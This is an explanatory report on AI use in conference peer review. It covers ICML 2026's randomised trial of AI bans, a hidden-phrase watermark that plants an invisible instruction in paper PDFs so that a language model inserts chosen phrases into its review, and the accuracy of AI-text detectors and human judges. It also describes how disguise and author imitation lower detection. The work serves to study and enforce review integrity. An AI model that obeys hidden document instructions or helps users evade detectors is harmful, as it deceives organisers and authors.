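ICLR lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it. Other conferences ban it, including ICML in 2025 and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV in 2026. ICML's 2025 ban evidently did not keep AI out, since Gusev found that MELD flagged 35.5% of the reviews of accepted papers, a rate between those for ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026. But nobody knows what the rate would have been without the ban. Organisers can only measure a ban's effect by applying different rules to similar papers and reviewers at the same time, as ICML did in 2026.

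According to ICML's policy page, the organisers adopted two rules to respect authors who did not want a language model to read their papers and to accommodate reviewers who already worked with AI. The first rule banned AI use, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The second let reviewers use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. Reviewers under the second rule could upload a submission only to services that do not train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it.

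Authors could demand the ban for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to accept it too. Kim and colleagues report that authors did so for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive rule and 49.9% accepted either. The organisers never assigned the ban to a reviewer who preferred the permissive rule.

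Within these limits, Kim and colleagues randomised both papers and reviewers. To compare papers, they took the 16,877 whose authors had accepted the permissive rule and moved a random tenth (1,686) to the ban. Only reviewers under the ban could review those papers, while reviewers under either rule could review the other 15,191.

The comparison of reviewers used people who had accepted either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. Of these reviewers, 1,008 were randomly assigned to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, reviews of the same paper could be compared.

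| Outcome | Papers under the ban | Papers under the permissive rule | Same paper: permissive-rule reviewers minus banned reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

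The choice of rule made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions. For reviewers of the same paper, the 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071 points. The difference in acceptance rates is less precise because, with 1,686 papers under the ban, chance alone could move it by about two percentage points either way.

Reviews were longer under the permissive rule, by about 7% in the comparison of papers and 5.5% in the comparison of reviewers.

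#### Why the quality ratings differ

Area chairs rated reviews of papers under the permissive rule 0.08 higher, a small effect. When reviewers under different rules assessed the same paper, the ratings hardly differed.

Chance may explain the discrepancy. Only 560 papers had ratings for reviewers from both groups, and the 95% interval for that comparison runs from −0.112 to 0.097, which includes 0.08.

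The two comparisons also involve different people. A paper that the researchers moved to the ban could go only to reviewers working under it, some of whom had asked for it. A paper left under the permissive rule could also go to reviewers who had asked to use AI. If those reviewers wrote longer or better reviews anyway, permissive-rule papers would get higher ratings even if the rule had no effect. The comparison of reviewers avoids this problem because everyone in it had agreed to work under either rule. It should also show an effect of the rule more clearly, since some reviewers of permissive-rule papers were under the ban.

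Some of the 0.08 difference may reflect length. Area chairs rated longer reviews higher, and the difference fell to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, which they cite, people rated reviews higher after researchers padded them without adding useful information.

### How many reviewers broke the ban?

There are three measures of AI use at ICML 2026, and they give very different answers:

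| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-phrase watermark | 1.5% | 2.9% | Reviews containing both phrases hidden in the paper |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% | Reviewers who reported any use of a language model |
| Pangram | 47.8% | 63.0% | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed |

The Pangram row groups reviews by the rule for the paper, and the other two rows group them by the rule for the reviewer. Pangram classed the remaining 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written.

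The watermark is an invisible instruction in the PDF that tells a language model to put two chosen phrases in its review. It catches a reviewer who gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the review form. It misses anyone who deletes the phrases, uses a model that ignores the instruction, or asks a model to polish a review without uploading the paper. Reviewers could also have learned about the method, which was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, say that the watermark may catch only some of the most careless cases.

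The survey covers uses that leave no trace in the review, such as asking a model to explain a proof. But it counts reviewers, so it doesn't show how much of a review came from a model. It also relies on reviewers admitting that they broke a rule. Kim and colleagues received 1,486 responses from a committee of nearly 20,000, and did not invite reviewers caught by the watermark. Reviewers with the top award for good reviewing were overrepresented, but correcting for this raised the figure only from 22.5% to 23.3%.

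Pangram can detect AI-written text even if the reviewer doesn't admit to using AI or upload the paper's PDF, but it can't detect a reviewer who used a model only to understand the paper. Its label for AI involvement also doesn't prove a violation, because the ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, and some of these may now reword sentences with a language model. Pangram can also be wrong. The researchers ran it on a sample of reviews, so the human-written share has a 95% interval of 45.9% to 58.4%.

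Pangram finds signs of AI in about 48% of reviews written under the ban, while fewer than a quarter of reviewers admit in the survey to using it. One would expect the survey figure to be higher, because the survey covers more kinds of use than Pangram can detect. Either many reviewers did not admit using AI, or those who used it were less likely to answer, or Pangram flagged many reviews that complied with the ban. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, so the true rate of rule-breaking is unknown, though it is very likely far above the 1.5% that the watermark caught.

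### The watermark's statistics and the 497 rejected papers

Although the watermark missed so much, it was the only one of the three measures that ICML used to punish reviewers, because its false positive rate is extremely low. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They point out that an ordinary detector depends on assumptions about how people write, so it may repeatedly and wrongly flag a person whose natural style resembles a model's. Their method needs no such assumptions, because the organisers choose the phrases at random.

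ICML compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. Suppose a reviewer writes a review without AI, and it happens to contain k of the N phrases in the dictionary. The reviewer's words have no influence on the draw, so the probability that both of the paper's phrases are among those k is

k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

If k is 8 and N is 170,000, this is about 1 in 516 million. The probability of at least one false match in a set of reviews is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual reviews. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight dictionary phrases, that sum would be about 1 in 9,700. For the actual reviews, Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of at least one false match, called the family-wise error rate, at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. By comparison, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag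 about 53 reviews if people had written all 53,000.

Common phrases can weaken this protection, since a review containing thousands of dictionary phrases would be much more likely to match by chance. Rao and colleagues therefore count how often dictionary phrases occur across all the reviews and, if the total is too high for the error rate they want, exclude the reviews or phrases that contribute most. They do this before checking which phrase belongs to which paper, so the exclusions can't favour or harm any particular reviewer. In a test on more than ten thousand reviews, the method produced no false positives.

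The calculation covers only matches that occur by chance. A review could also match because the reviewer noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it in a complaint, so a person checked every match at ICML. A confirmed match shows that the reviewer used a model at some point while writing the review, which was enough to break the ban. The model may not have written the whole review.

The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban. They deleted these reviews. For 51 reviewers with matches in more than half of their reviews, they deleted the rest as well and removed the reviewer from the reviewer pool. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 submissions for which they owed reviews, about 2% of all papers. (The organisers' announcement at first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and they later corrected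 it.)

Agarwal and colleagues defend the rejections on the grounds that the reviewers had explicitly agreed not to use AI and then broke that agreement. They do not judge the quality of the reviews. The rejections also penalized co-authors who had not broken the rule, and area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews. Reviewers under the permissive rule faced no action over matches in their reviews.

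### What the trial shows about bans

The ban reduced AI use. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram found signs of AI in 64.6% of reviews under the permissive rule and 51.8% under the ban, a drop of about a fifth. Pangram's mistakes are unlikely to explain this gap, because random assignment made the two groups alike, so errors on human-written text should affect both about equally.

Without random assignment, the ban's effect would have looked much larger. Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for the ban, and 29.0% among those who had asked for the permissive rule. Most of that 30-point gap probably reflects differences between the people who asked for each rule.

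The survey suggests why the ban only partly worked. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7% said they were following the rules. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or questionable uses of AI often blamed their workload, a lack of time or unclear limits. Some respondents praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

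The permissive rule, which banned only some uses, was no easier to enforce. Under it, 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one forbidden use: 24.2% had used a model to think of feedback or questions, 16.2% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Another 40.7% had asked a model to check technical correctness, which the rule did not mention. Conferences can't see what reviewers type into a chatbot, so Kim and colleagues suggest that organisers may do better to offer clear guidance and examples than to impose strict rules they can't enforce.

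AI could still influence scores even though the choice of rule had almost no effect on them. By Pangram's labels, that choice changed whether AI was involved in only about one review in eight. If AI raised the score by a tenth of a point in each of those reviews, the average would rise by only about 0.01, too little for either comparison to detect reliably. An effect of half a point would raise the average by about 0.06, which the comparison of papers would probably have detected. This calculation is rough because the rules also affected uses that Pangram can't detect. Still, the result is much better evidence that ICML's choice between these two rules hardly matters for decisions than that a reviewer's use of AI hardly matters for them.

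The trial provides even less evidence about reviews written entirely by AI, because both rules prohibited them. Some reviewers submitted them anyway, but Kim and colleagues grouped mixed and AI-generated reviews together in their Pangram results, so the number of fully AI-written reviews under each rule is unknown. A later trial at NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. It should provide more evidence about AI assistance, but organisers would have to choose at random which papers receive a fully AI-written review to measure how such reviews affect decisions.

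## How accurate are automatic detectors of AI text?

Many estimates of AI use in papers and reviews depend on detectors. The best commercial detectors almost never flag text that a person wrote unaided, and they catch nearly all text that a model wrote from a plain instruction. They do worse on text that a person and a model produced together. This matters in peer review because many rules let reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to write it.

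### How detectors work

A detector scores a text and flags it as AI-written if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold causes fewer false positives but lets more AI text through, so recall figures are comparable only at similar false positive rates.

#### Scores based on predictability

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The log-likelihood method averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appear. An average of −2 means the model typically gave the actual token a probability of about 14%, and an average of −3 means about 5%. Chatbots tend to produce probable words, so a high average suggests that AI wrote the text.

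Stock phrases are easy to predict whoever writes them, however. Fast-DetectGPT therefore compares the text with other tokens that a model might have chosen at the same positions. If L is the log-likelihood of the actual text, μ the average for the alternatives and σ their standard deviation, the score is

(L − μ) / σ.

Suppose a review has an L of −2.0, a μ of −2.6 and a σ of 0.2. Its score is 3, so it is far more predictable than the alternatives and probably came from a model. If L were −2.7, the score would be −0.5, which is more typical of human writing.

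Binoculars compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. An unusual topic raises both, so the comparison removes some of the topic's effect.

Detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars need no examples of AI text to learn from, but they depend heavily on the models that do the scoring. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on text from four recent chat models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. With thresholds that flagged 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 17.0% of the AI texts. Binoculars caught 0.6%, less than the 1% expected from flagging 1% of all texts at random.

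#### Classifiers trained on pairs of texts

Pangram and MELD are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI text. For each human text, the developers have a language model write a counterpart on the same topic and of similar length, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising the topic. To reduce false positives, Pangram's developers also search for human texts that resemble AI text and train on those. The company describes detection as a kind of author identification, in which a chatbot counts as one author with consistent habits. GPTZero is also a trained classifier, though its developers publish few details.

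MELD represents each token as a point in a 48-dimensional space. Training adds eight reference points for human writing and one for each of seven families of models, such as GPT and Llama. A token scores high if it lies much closer to a model family's point than to the nearest human point. MELD averages the highest quarter of the token scores, so a few AI-written paragraphs can raise the score of a long document.

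A detector's training examples determine what its flags mean. Li and colleagues trained MELD partly on passages from arXiv papers that models had polished or paraphrased, which they counted as AI text. When they ran MELD on real arXiv papers, it classified fewer than 2% of the flagged sections as written from scratch by a model and most of the rest as polished or paraphrased. This helps explain why MELD flagged so many more ICLR reviews than GigaCheck did. A conference that allows polishing would consider a flag on a polished review a false positive, even though MELD was trained to flag such text.

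#### Grading the extent of editing

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of mixing human and AI text. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has one author. If a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the ideas come from the person and the wording from the model, so it makes no sense to assign each word to either. EditLens handles the second case by estimating how much a model changed the text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

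To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues took human texts from before the release of large language models and had models edit them under 303 instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive". They measured the distance between each original and its edited version by comparing numerical representations of their meaning or by counting how many phrases in the new version had a close match in the old one. EditLens then learned to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since a conference doesn't have the original. This works because models edit in recognisable ways. For example, the word "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026).

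In Thai and colleagues' own test, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy. Three of the four authors worked at Pangram Labs, which sells a version of EditLens as Pangram 3.0. The training texts for EditLens were product reviews, stories, news and educational articles, so its accuracy on peer reviews could differ.

A single score also hides how the editing is distributed. Heavy rewriting of half a review can produce the same total as light rewording of all of it. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a method that scores each word to separate these cases. Its totals rank texts much as EditLens does, with a correlation of at least 0.91, but this agreement doesn't show that either detector is accurate.

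#### Comparison with AI reviews of the same paper

Organisers have the paper under review, which a general-purpose detector lacks, so they can have several models review it and check how closely a submitted review resembles the AI reviews. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tried this with 45 AI reviews per paper. The best version caught more than 98% of fully AI-generated reviews, but it flagged 4% of AI-polished reviews and 2% of reviews that people had written unaided. A human review that raises the obvious objections to a paper will also resemble the AI reviews.

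### A test on 50,156 peer reviews

Saha and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether detectors can enforce a rule that allows reviewers to use AI only for polishing. They started with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier, and had language models produce four kinds of review for the same papers. For the first two kinds, the model received the paper and the conference's guidelines, either alone or with general advice on reviewing. For the third, it also received the main points of a human review and expanded them. For the fourth, it received only the human review and was told to improve the language and preserve the content.

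The dataset of 50,156 reviews includes an easier set of 18,122 AI-assisted reviews from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It also includes a harder set of 26,535 from five other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with more varied instructions, and another 2,000 reviews that commercial software had rewritten to look human.

The table gives the share of the harder set and of the human reviews that each detector labelled as AI. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a review as mixed, and the table does not count mixed labels.

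| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| AI-generated, with added reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Expanded by AI from human points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Human-written and AI-polished | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
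| Human-written | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pangram's recall across both kinds of fully AI-generated review was 98.3%, and GPTZero's was 95.8%. Pangram labeled none of the unaided human reviews as AI or mixed. The three open-source methods performed much worse. Fast-DetectGPT had caught every fully generated review in the easier set, but its recall fell with newer models and more varied instructions. Letting Fast-DetectGPT take the paper into account raised its recall by a few points but also raised its error rate on polished reviews from 4.6% to 9.5%.

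The human reviews come from a public dataset that the developers of Pangram and GPTZero may have used for training. If so, the detectors might have recognised these particular reviews as human, and their error rates on new human reviews would be higher. Saha and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain Pangram's error rate of zero, because the company reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000 on human text, but that is the company's own figure. Emi reported stronger evidence from a control in which no ICLR review from 2022 received the "fully AI-generated" label, although those reviews may also have been used for training.

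#### Polished reviews

Pangram's error rate on polished reviews was 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% for a Qwen model. Saha and colleagues checked the wrongly flagged reviews by hand and confirmed that the models had not added technical content. In one review, the model changed "the evaluation methods require more work" to "the evaluation methods could be strengthened". The criticism is the same, but the model chose the words, so a detector can use little besides the model's style to classify the review.

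Pangram labelled 74.7% of reviews with ordinary polishing as human, while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% as human and most of the rest as mixed. The share of "mixed" reviews therefore means something different for each product.

Reviewers who ask a model only to polish a review can easily get new content as well. When Saha and colleagues attached the paper, set a generous word limit or left out the instruction to preserve content, models often added their own criticisms. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews as AI. Using a grammar checker carried much less risk of an AI label. After the researchers accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 as human, 11 as mixed and none as AI.

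#### Reviews expanded from human points

Pangram labelled all of the expanded reviews in the easier set as AI. In the harder set, it labelled 92.6% as AI and 5.8% as mixed. The points given to the model averaged 163 words and the finished reviews averaged 679, so the model wrote most of the prose. The label is misleading only if readers take it to mean that no person assessed the paper.

Saha and colleagues say that "mixed" best describes these reviews, but they count them as violations of a rule that allows AI only for polishing, because the model had the paper and elaborated on the reviewer's points. By that standard, Pangram's flags on these reviews would be correct for enforcing the rule, and wrong only if used to count reviews written without human judgement.

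### What the error rates mean for ICLR 2026

Emi's scan labelled 15,899 of about 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Nobody knows how many reviewers had a model polish their text, but suppose it was 30% of reviews, or 22,740. An error rate of 3.1% would then produce

22,740 × 0.031 ≈ 705

wrong flags, about 4% of all the flags. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption about all ICLR 2026 reviews | Share of these labelled AI | Flags | Share of the 15,899 flags |
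|---|---|---|---|
| 30% polished | 3.1% | 705 | 4% |
| 100% polished | 3.1% | 2,350 | 15% |
| 100% polished, with the model that causes most errors | 5.5% | 4,169 | 26% |
| 10% expanded from human points | 92.6% | 7,019 | 44% |

Careful polishing therefore cannot explain the 21% figure, even if every reviewer did it. Careless polishing, where the model has the paper and a loose instruction, could explain more. If all 22,740 reviews in the first example were polished this way, a 20% flag rate would produce about 4,500 flags, or 29% of all flags. Notes expanded by a model could explain the most, because Pangram flags almost all of them. They may well be common, since about one in six reviewers under ICML's permissive rule admitted having a model draft an outline or part of a review.

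Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% figure probably overstates how many reviews were fully AI-generated. That is reasonable, but how much it overstates this depends almost entirely on how many reviewers gave a model their own points to expand. The figure is still good evidence that models wrote most of the prose in about a fifth of the reviews.

The same error rate can make a much larger share of flags wrong when AI-generated reviews are rare. If a conference had 10,000 reviews, of which 100 were fully AI-generated and 3,000 were polished, Pangram would correctly flag about 98 and wrongly flag about 93. Nearly half of its flags would be wrong, compared with 4% in the ICLR example. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026), a newsletter essay about an accusation against the writer of a prize-winning story, discusses what a detector's reported accuracy means for its output on a particular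 text. This depends on both the detector's error rates and how common AI text is among the texts it examines.

### Independent tests

The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) explains that outsiders cannot easily verify detector companies' accuracy claims, because they rest on private data and methods. In 2025, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector. Their collection contained 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and an equal number of AI texts from four models, according to the website GradPilot.

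Jabarian and Imas compared the detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that an organisation is willing to accept. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without losing accuracy. The commercial tools did well on longer texts but worse on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth Review.

Epoch AI repeated the test in June 2026 with newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. When the models wrote from a short, plain instruction, the three detectors together missed the AI text in only 3 of 891 verdicts.

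The detectors missed more AI text when Epoch AI had the models imitate a particular author. Pangram missed 10% of these passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones, and GPTZero missed almost the same shares. Scientific prose was the hardest genre for all three detectors, perhaps because its conventions leave less room for a personal style. Reviewers might cause such misses unintentionally by asking a model to match their earlier reviews. Deliberate disguise can lower recall much further, so a detector that does well on ordinary AI text may still miss text from someone trying to avoid detection.

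#### New models and new versions

A detector may perform worse for a while after a new model is released. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), the biologist Richard She removed a section from each of ten human-written papers and had models rewrite it. The detector Pangram labelled every section by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as fully AI-generated. It gave the same label to seven of ten abstracts, eight of ten introductions and nine of ten discussions by GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had just released. Pangram still flagged most of the text in the longer sections that it did not label as fully AI-generated.

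Detectors can also make more errors on text from models they were not trained on. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on their own dataset of peer reviews, and it beat the commercial detectors on reviews from models it had seen in training. When they left the Qwen model's reviews out of training, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews that Qwen had polished. When they left out a Llama model's reviews instead, recall on that model's fully AI-generated reviews fell to about 90%. Organisers cannot know in advance which models reviewers will use, so they cannot predict which of these errors to expect.

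Developers also replace their detectors often. Pangram 4 came out on 29 July 2026, after all these tests. The company reports that it misses 0.34% of AI texts, compared with 1.99% for Pangram 3, and wrongly flags about 1 in 24,000 human texts. Kharisma's *Pangram 4 review* (2026) noted in early August that no third party had tested it yet. Neither of Pangram 4's reported error rates covers polished text, for which the older version's 3.1% is still the best available guide.

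Thresholds can also fail outside the conditions they were set in. Li and colleagues chose a threshold for MELD that should have flagged 1% of human texts. It flagged 1.6% of the human texts in a separate set, and 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. A conference that relies on MELD would need to set the threshold on its own older reviews and check the short ones separately.

### Writers whose first language is not English

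Early detectors were biased against non-native writers of English, according to a 2023 study that Li and colleagues cite. This is probably because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more common words, which makes their prose more predictable. Methods that score predictability directly are particularly at risk of this bias.

The best trained classifiers show less sign of mistaking non-native English for AI text. In a test by She, Pangram flagged none of the 1,000 biomedical papers from 2021 used as a control. Among papers from 2025, it found AI text in 32% of those from South Korean institutions, 26% of those from Chinese institutions and 7.4% of those from American ones. If non-native English alone had caused this difference, Pangram should have flagged some of the 2021 papers too, assuming enough of them had non-native authors. The difference therefore probably reflects greater use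 of AI at the South Korean and Chinese institutions.

Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, cites a similar check by another blogger. Pangram flagged none of 150 *Pan African Review* articles published before 2024, but with a sample that small, its false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. Pangram's developers may also have trained it on some of the older texts in both checks.

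Even if a detector treats everyone's unaided prose alike, non-native writers may still face more false accusations, because they have more reason to use a model to polish or translate their reviews. To imitate translated reviews, Saha and colleagues translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese with one service and back into English with another. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results as AI for every combination of language and services they used.

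### What each use requires

An organiser can use a detector to estimate the share of AI text in a collection, to decide which texts to check more closely, or to justify a punishment. A detector that is accurate enough to estimate the share may be far too inaccurate to justify a punishment.

#### Estimating a share

An estimate can tolerate many individual errors if their average rate is known. For a flagged share q, recall r and false positive rate f, the correction that Elazar and Antoniak applied to arXiv papers gives a true share of

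(q − f) / (r − f).

For example, if a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 20% of texts, the true share of AI text is about 20.5%. The missed AI texts and the false positives nearly cancel out, even though many individual labels are wrong.

This works only if f fits the mixture of texts in the collection. In the ICLR example with 30% polished reviews, subtracting the 705 wrong flags and adjusting for recall gives an estimate that 20.4% of all reviews are fully AI-generated. If another 10% were expanded from human points, the estimate falls to 11.0%. An honest estimate for ICLR would therefore be a range, or be labeled as an estimate of AI-written prose rather than AI-written reviews. When the Pew Research Center found signs of AI in about 10% of a sample of webpages, it said that the result described large collections and could not be used to label any single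 document, as the marketing site Relevant Audience reports.

#### Prompting a closer look

A wrong flag does little harm if its only effect is that an area chair reads a review more carefully. ICLR used detectors this way. It also required two detectors to agree, which should reduce errors, but it is hard to know by how much. If Pangram and GPTZero made unrelated mistakes, the two together would wrongly flag only about 0.1% of polished reviews, or 24 of the 22,740 in the example. If they made mistakes on the same reviews, the rate would stay near 3%. The actual rate is probably in between, since both detectors look for patterns in the writing of the same few models.

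A chair who takes a closer look at a flagged review has to judge the review itself. If the chair discounts a correct objection because of a mistaken flag, a minor detector error becomes a serious one for the conference.

#### Punishing a person

Punishing a reviewer for using AI requires strong evidence about that reviewer's text. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. The larger number assumes that every reviewer used AI to polish their writing, but if only 30% did, about 700 would still be wrongly accused. ICML's hidden-phrase watermark, by contrast, was very unlikely to produce even one false match.

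Saha and colleagues are right that current detectors cannot, on their own, enforce a rule that allows AI only for polishing. A total ban is easier to enforce because polishing also breaks the rule, so a flag is wrong only if the text was unaided. But if organisers punished only reviews that Pangram labelled as AI, they would miss about 97% of polished reviews. If they also punished reviews labelled as mixed, they would still miss about three quarters, and they would punish some people who had used only a grammar checker, which ICML's ban allowed.

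Their 3.1% figure does not apply directly to whole papers, such as those NeurIPS rejected from its position paper track. A review usually fits into one of Pangram's windows, so tests on reviews don't measure how often an author's style triggers the detector in multiple windows of the same paper.

The length of the submitted text can also change the result. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words that he says he wrote without AI. Pangram labelled the whole essay 100% human but a section of about 300 words from it 100% AI, both with high confidence. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but many peer reviews are about as long as that section.

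People who write their own text usually have no quick way to prove it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience whose writing sample was flagged by several detectors. She told the prospective client that she had written it herself, but didn't pursue the matter because the job was minor. A reviewer who risks having a paper rejected has more at stake, and would need drafts or a record of exchanges with the model to answer the accusation.

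## How well can people recognise AI text?

Authors who suspect that a chatbot reviewed their paper often have only their own reading to rely on. Even where organisers run a detector, a person usually decides what to do about flagged text. In most experiments, people who judged whether scientific abstracts were AI-written did little better than chance. Some people who regularly write or edit with language models do far better, though the evidence comes from tests on newspaper and magazine articles.

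As with detectors, recall means little without the false positive rate. Someone who cannot tell AI texts from human ones will flag the same share of both, so a fairer measure is recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0 points for guessing and 100 for a perfect judge.

### The first studies

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Gao, Howard and colleagues tested whether people could recognise abstracts it had written (*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, 2023). They took 50 abstracts from leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write its own version of each from the title and the journal's name. Four members of the research team then read 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were generated. They recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated.

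A detector built for an older model did better than the human readers on the same abstracts. It caught 86% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the real ones, although Gao and colleagues chose its threshold using those same texts. Its scores were about the same for the generated abstracts that people caught and the ones they missed, which suggests that the readers and the software relied on different evidence.

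*Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (Casal and Kessler, 2023) tested 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of applied linguistics journals. Each read four abstracts from a pool of eight, half of them published and half written by GPT-4 from the same articles. The linguists were right 38.9% of the time, and none identified all four correctly. Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the linguists did worse than chance. They would have scored about the same by answering "not sure" 22% of the time and guessing otherwise.

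Seven of the linguists explained their choices in interviews. They tended to attribute smooth, coherent abstracts to humans and awkwardly connected ones to AI, but they were right in only two of the nine cases where they used this clue. They also took specific details as a sign of a human author, and were right in two of seven cases.

Reviewers may recognise AI text more easily when they see more of it. In *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*, a study from the same year, seven of 13 expert reviewers identified the AI abstract on a familiar topic, and four identified the one on the least familiar topic. When they also saw the introduction and reference list, they identified about two texts in three.

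### People who write with language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report the best results in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines, each under 1,000 words, and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Freelancers labelled the articles in batches of 60, half of them human-written, and explained every decision.

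Four of the freelancers never used language models or didn't use them for writing. On the first batch they flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used language models for writing or editing, flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. Three of the first four also wrote or edited for a living, so professional writing experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI text.

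The five experts went on to label four more batches. These included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, articles that a model had paraphrased, and articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. For the last batch, o1-pro received a guidebook of the experts' own clues and instructions to avoid them. Taking the majority vote of the five experts, Russell and colleagues found one error in 300 articles. They also ran detectors on the same texts:

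| Judge | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Disguised o1-pro articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experts | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the experts, judged singly | 86.9% | 5.6% | 74.0% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| Pangram, version trained on disguised text | 99.3% | 2.7% | 96.7% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars | 66.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

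The experts' majority vote was much more reliable than their individual judgments. One expert caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, but the other four outvoted that expert. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 99% of the time. A conference author judging a review alone can be expected to do no better than a single expert.

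The study's title describes people who often write with ChatGPT as good detectors of AI text, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because Russell and colleagues chose the experts partly for their performance. After one frequent user did almost perfectly in a pilot, they recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and tested them on five articles that most of the first readers had got wrong. Five passed, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the first batch. Frequent use of language models therefore doesn't guarantee the skill, even among professional editors and writers. The selection also inflates the results on the first batch, but the experts' majority vote made only one mistake on the 240 new articles in the later batches.

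Expert panels would be hard to use at the scale of a conference. The freelancers read about ten articles an hour. At that pace, having five of them judge each of the 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 would take roughly 38,000 person-hours.

### Abstracts, introductions and proposals

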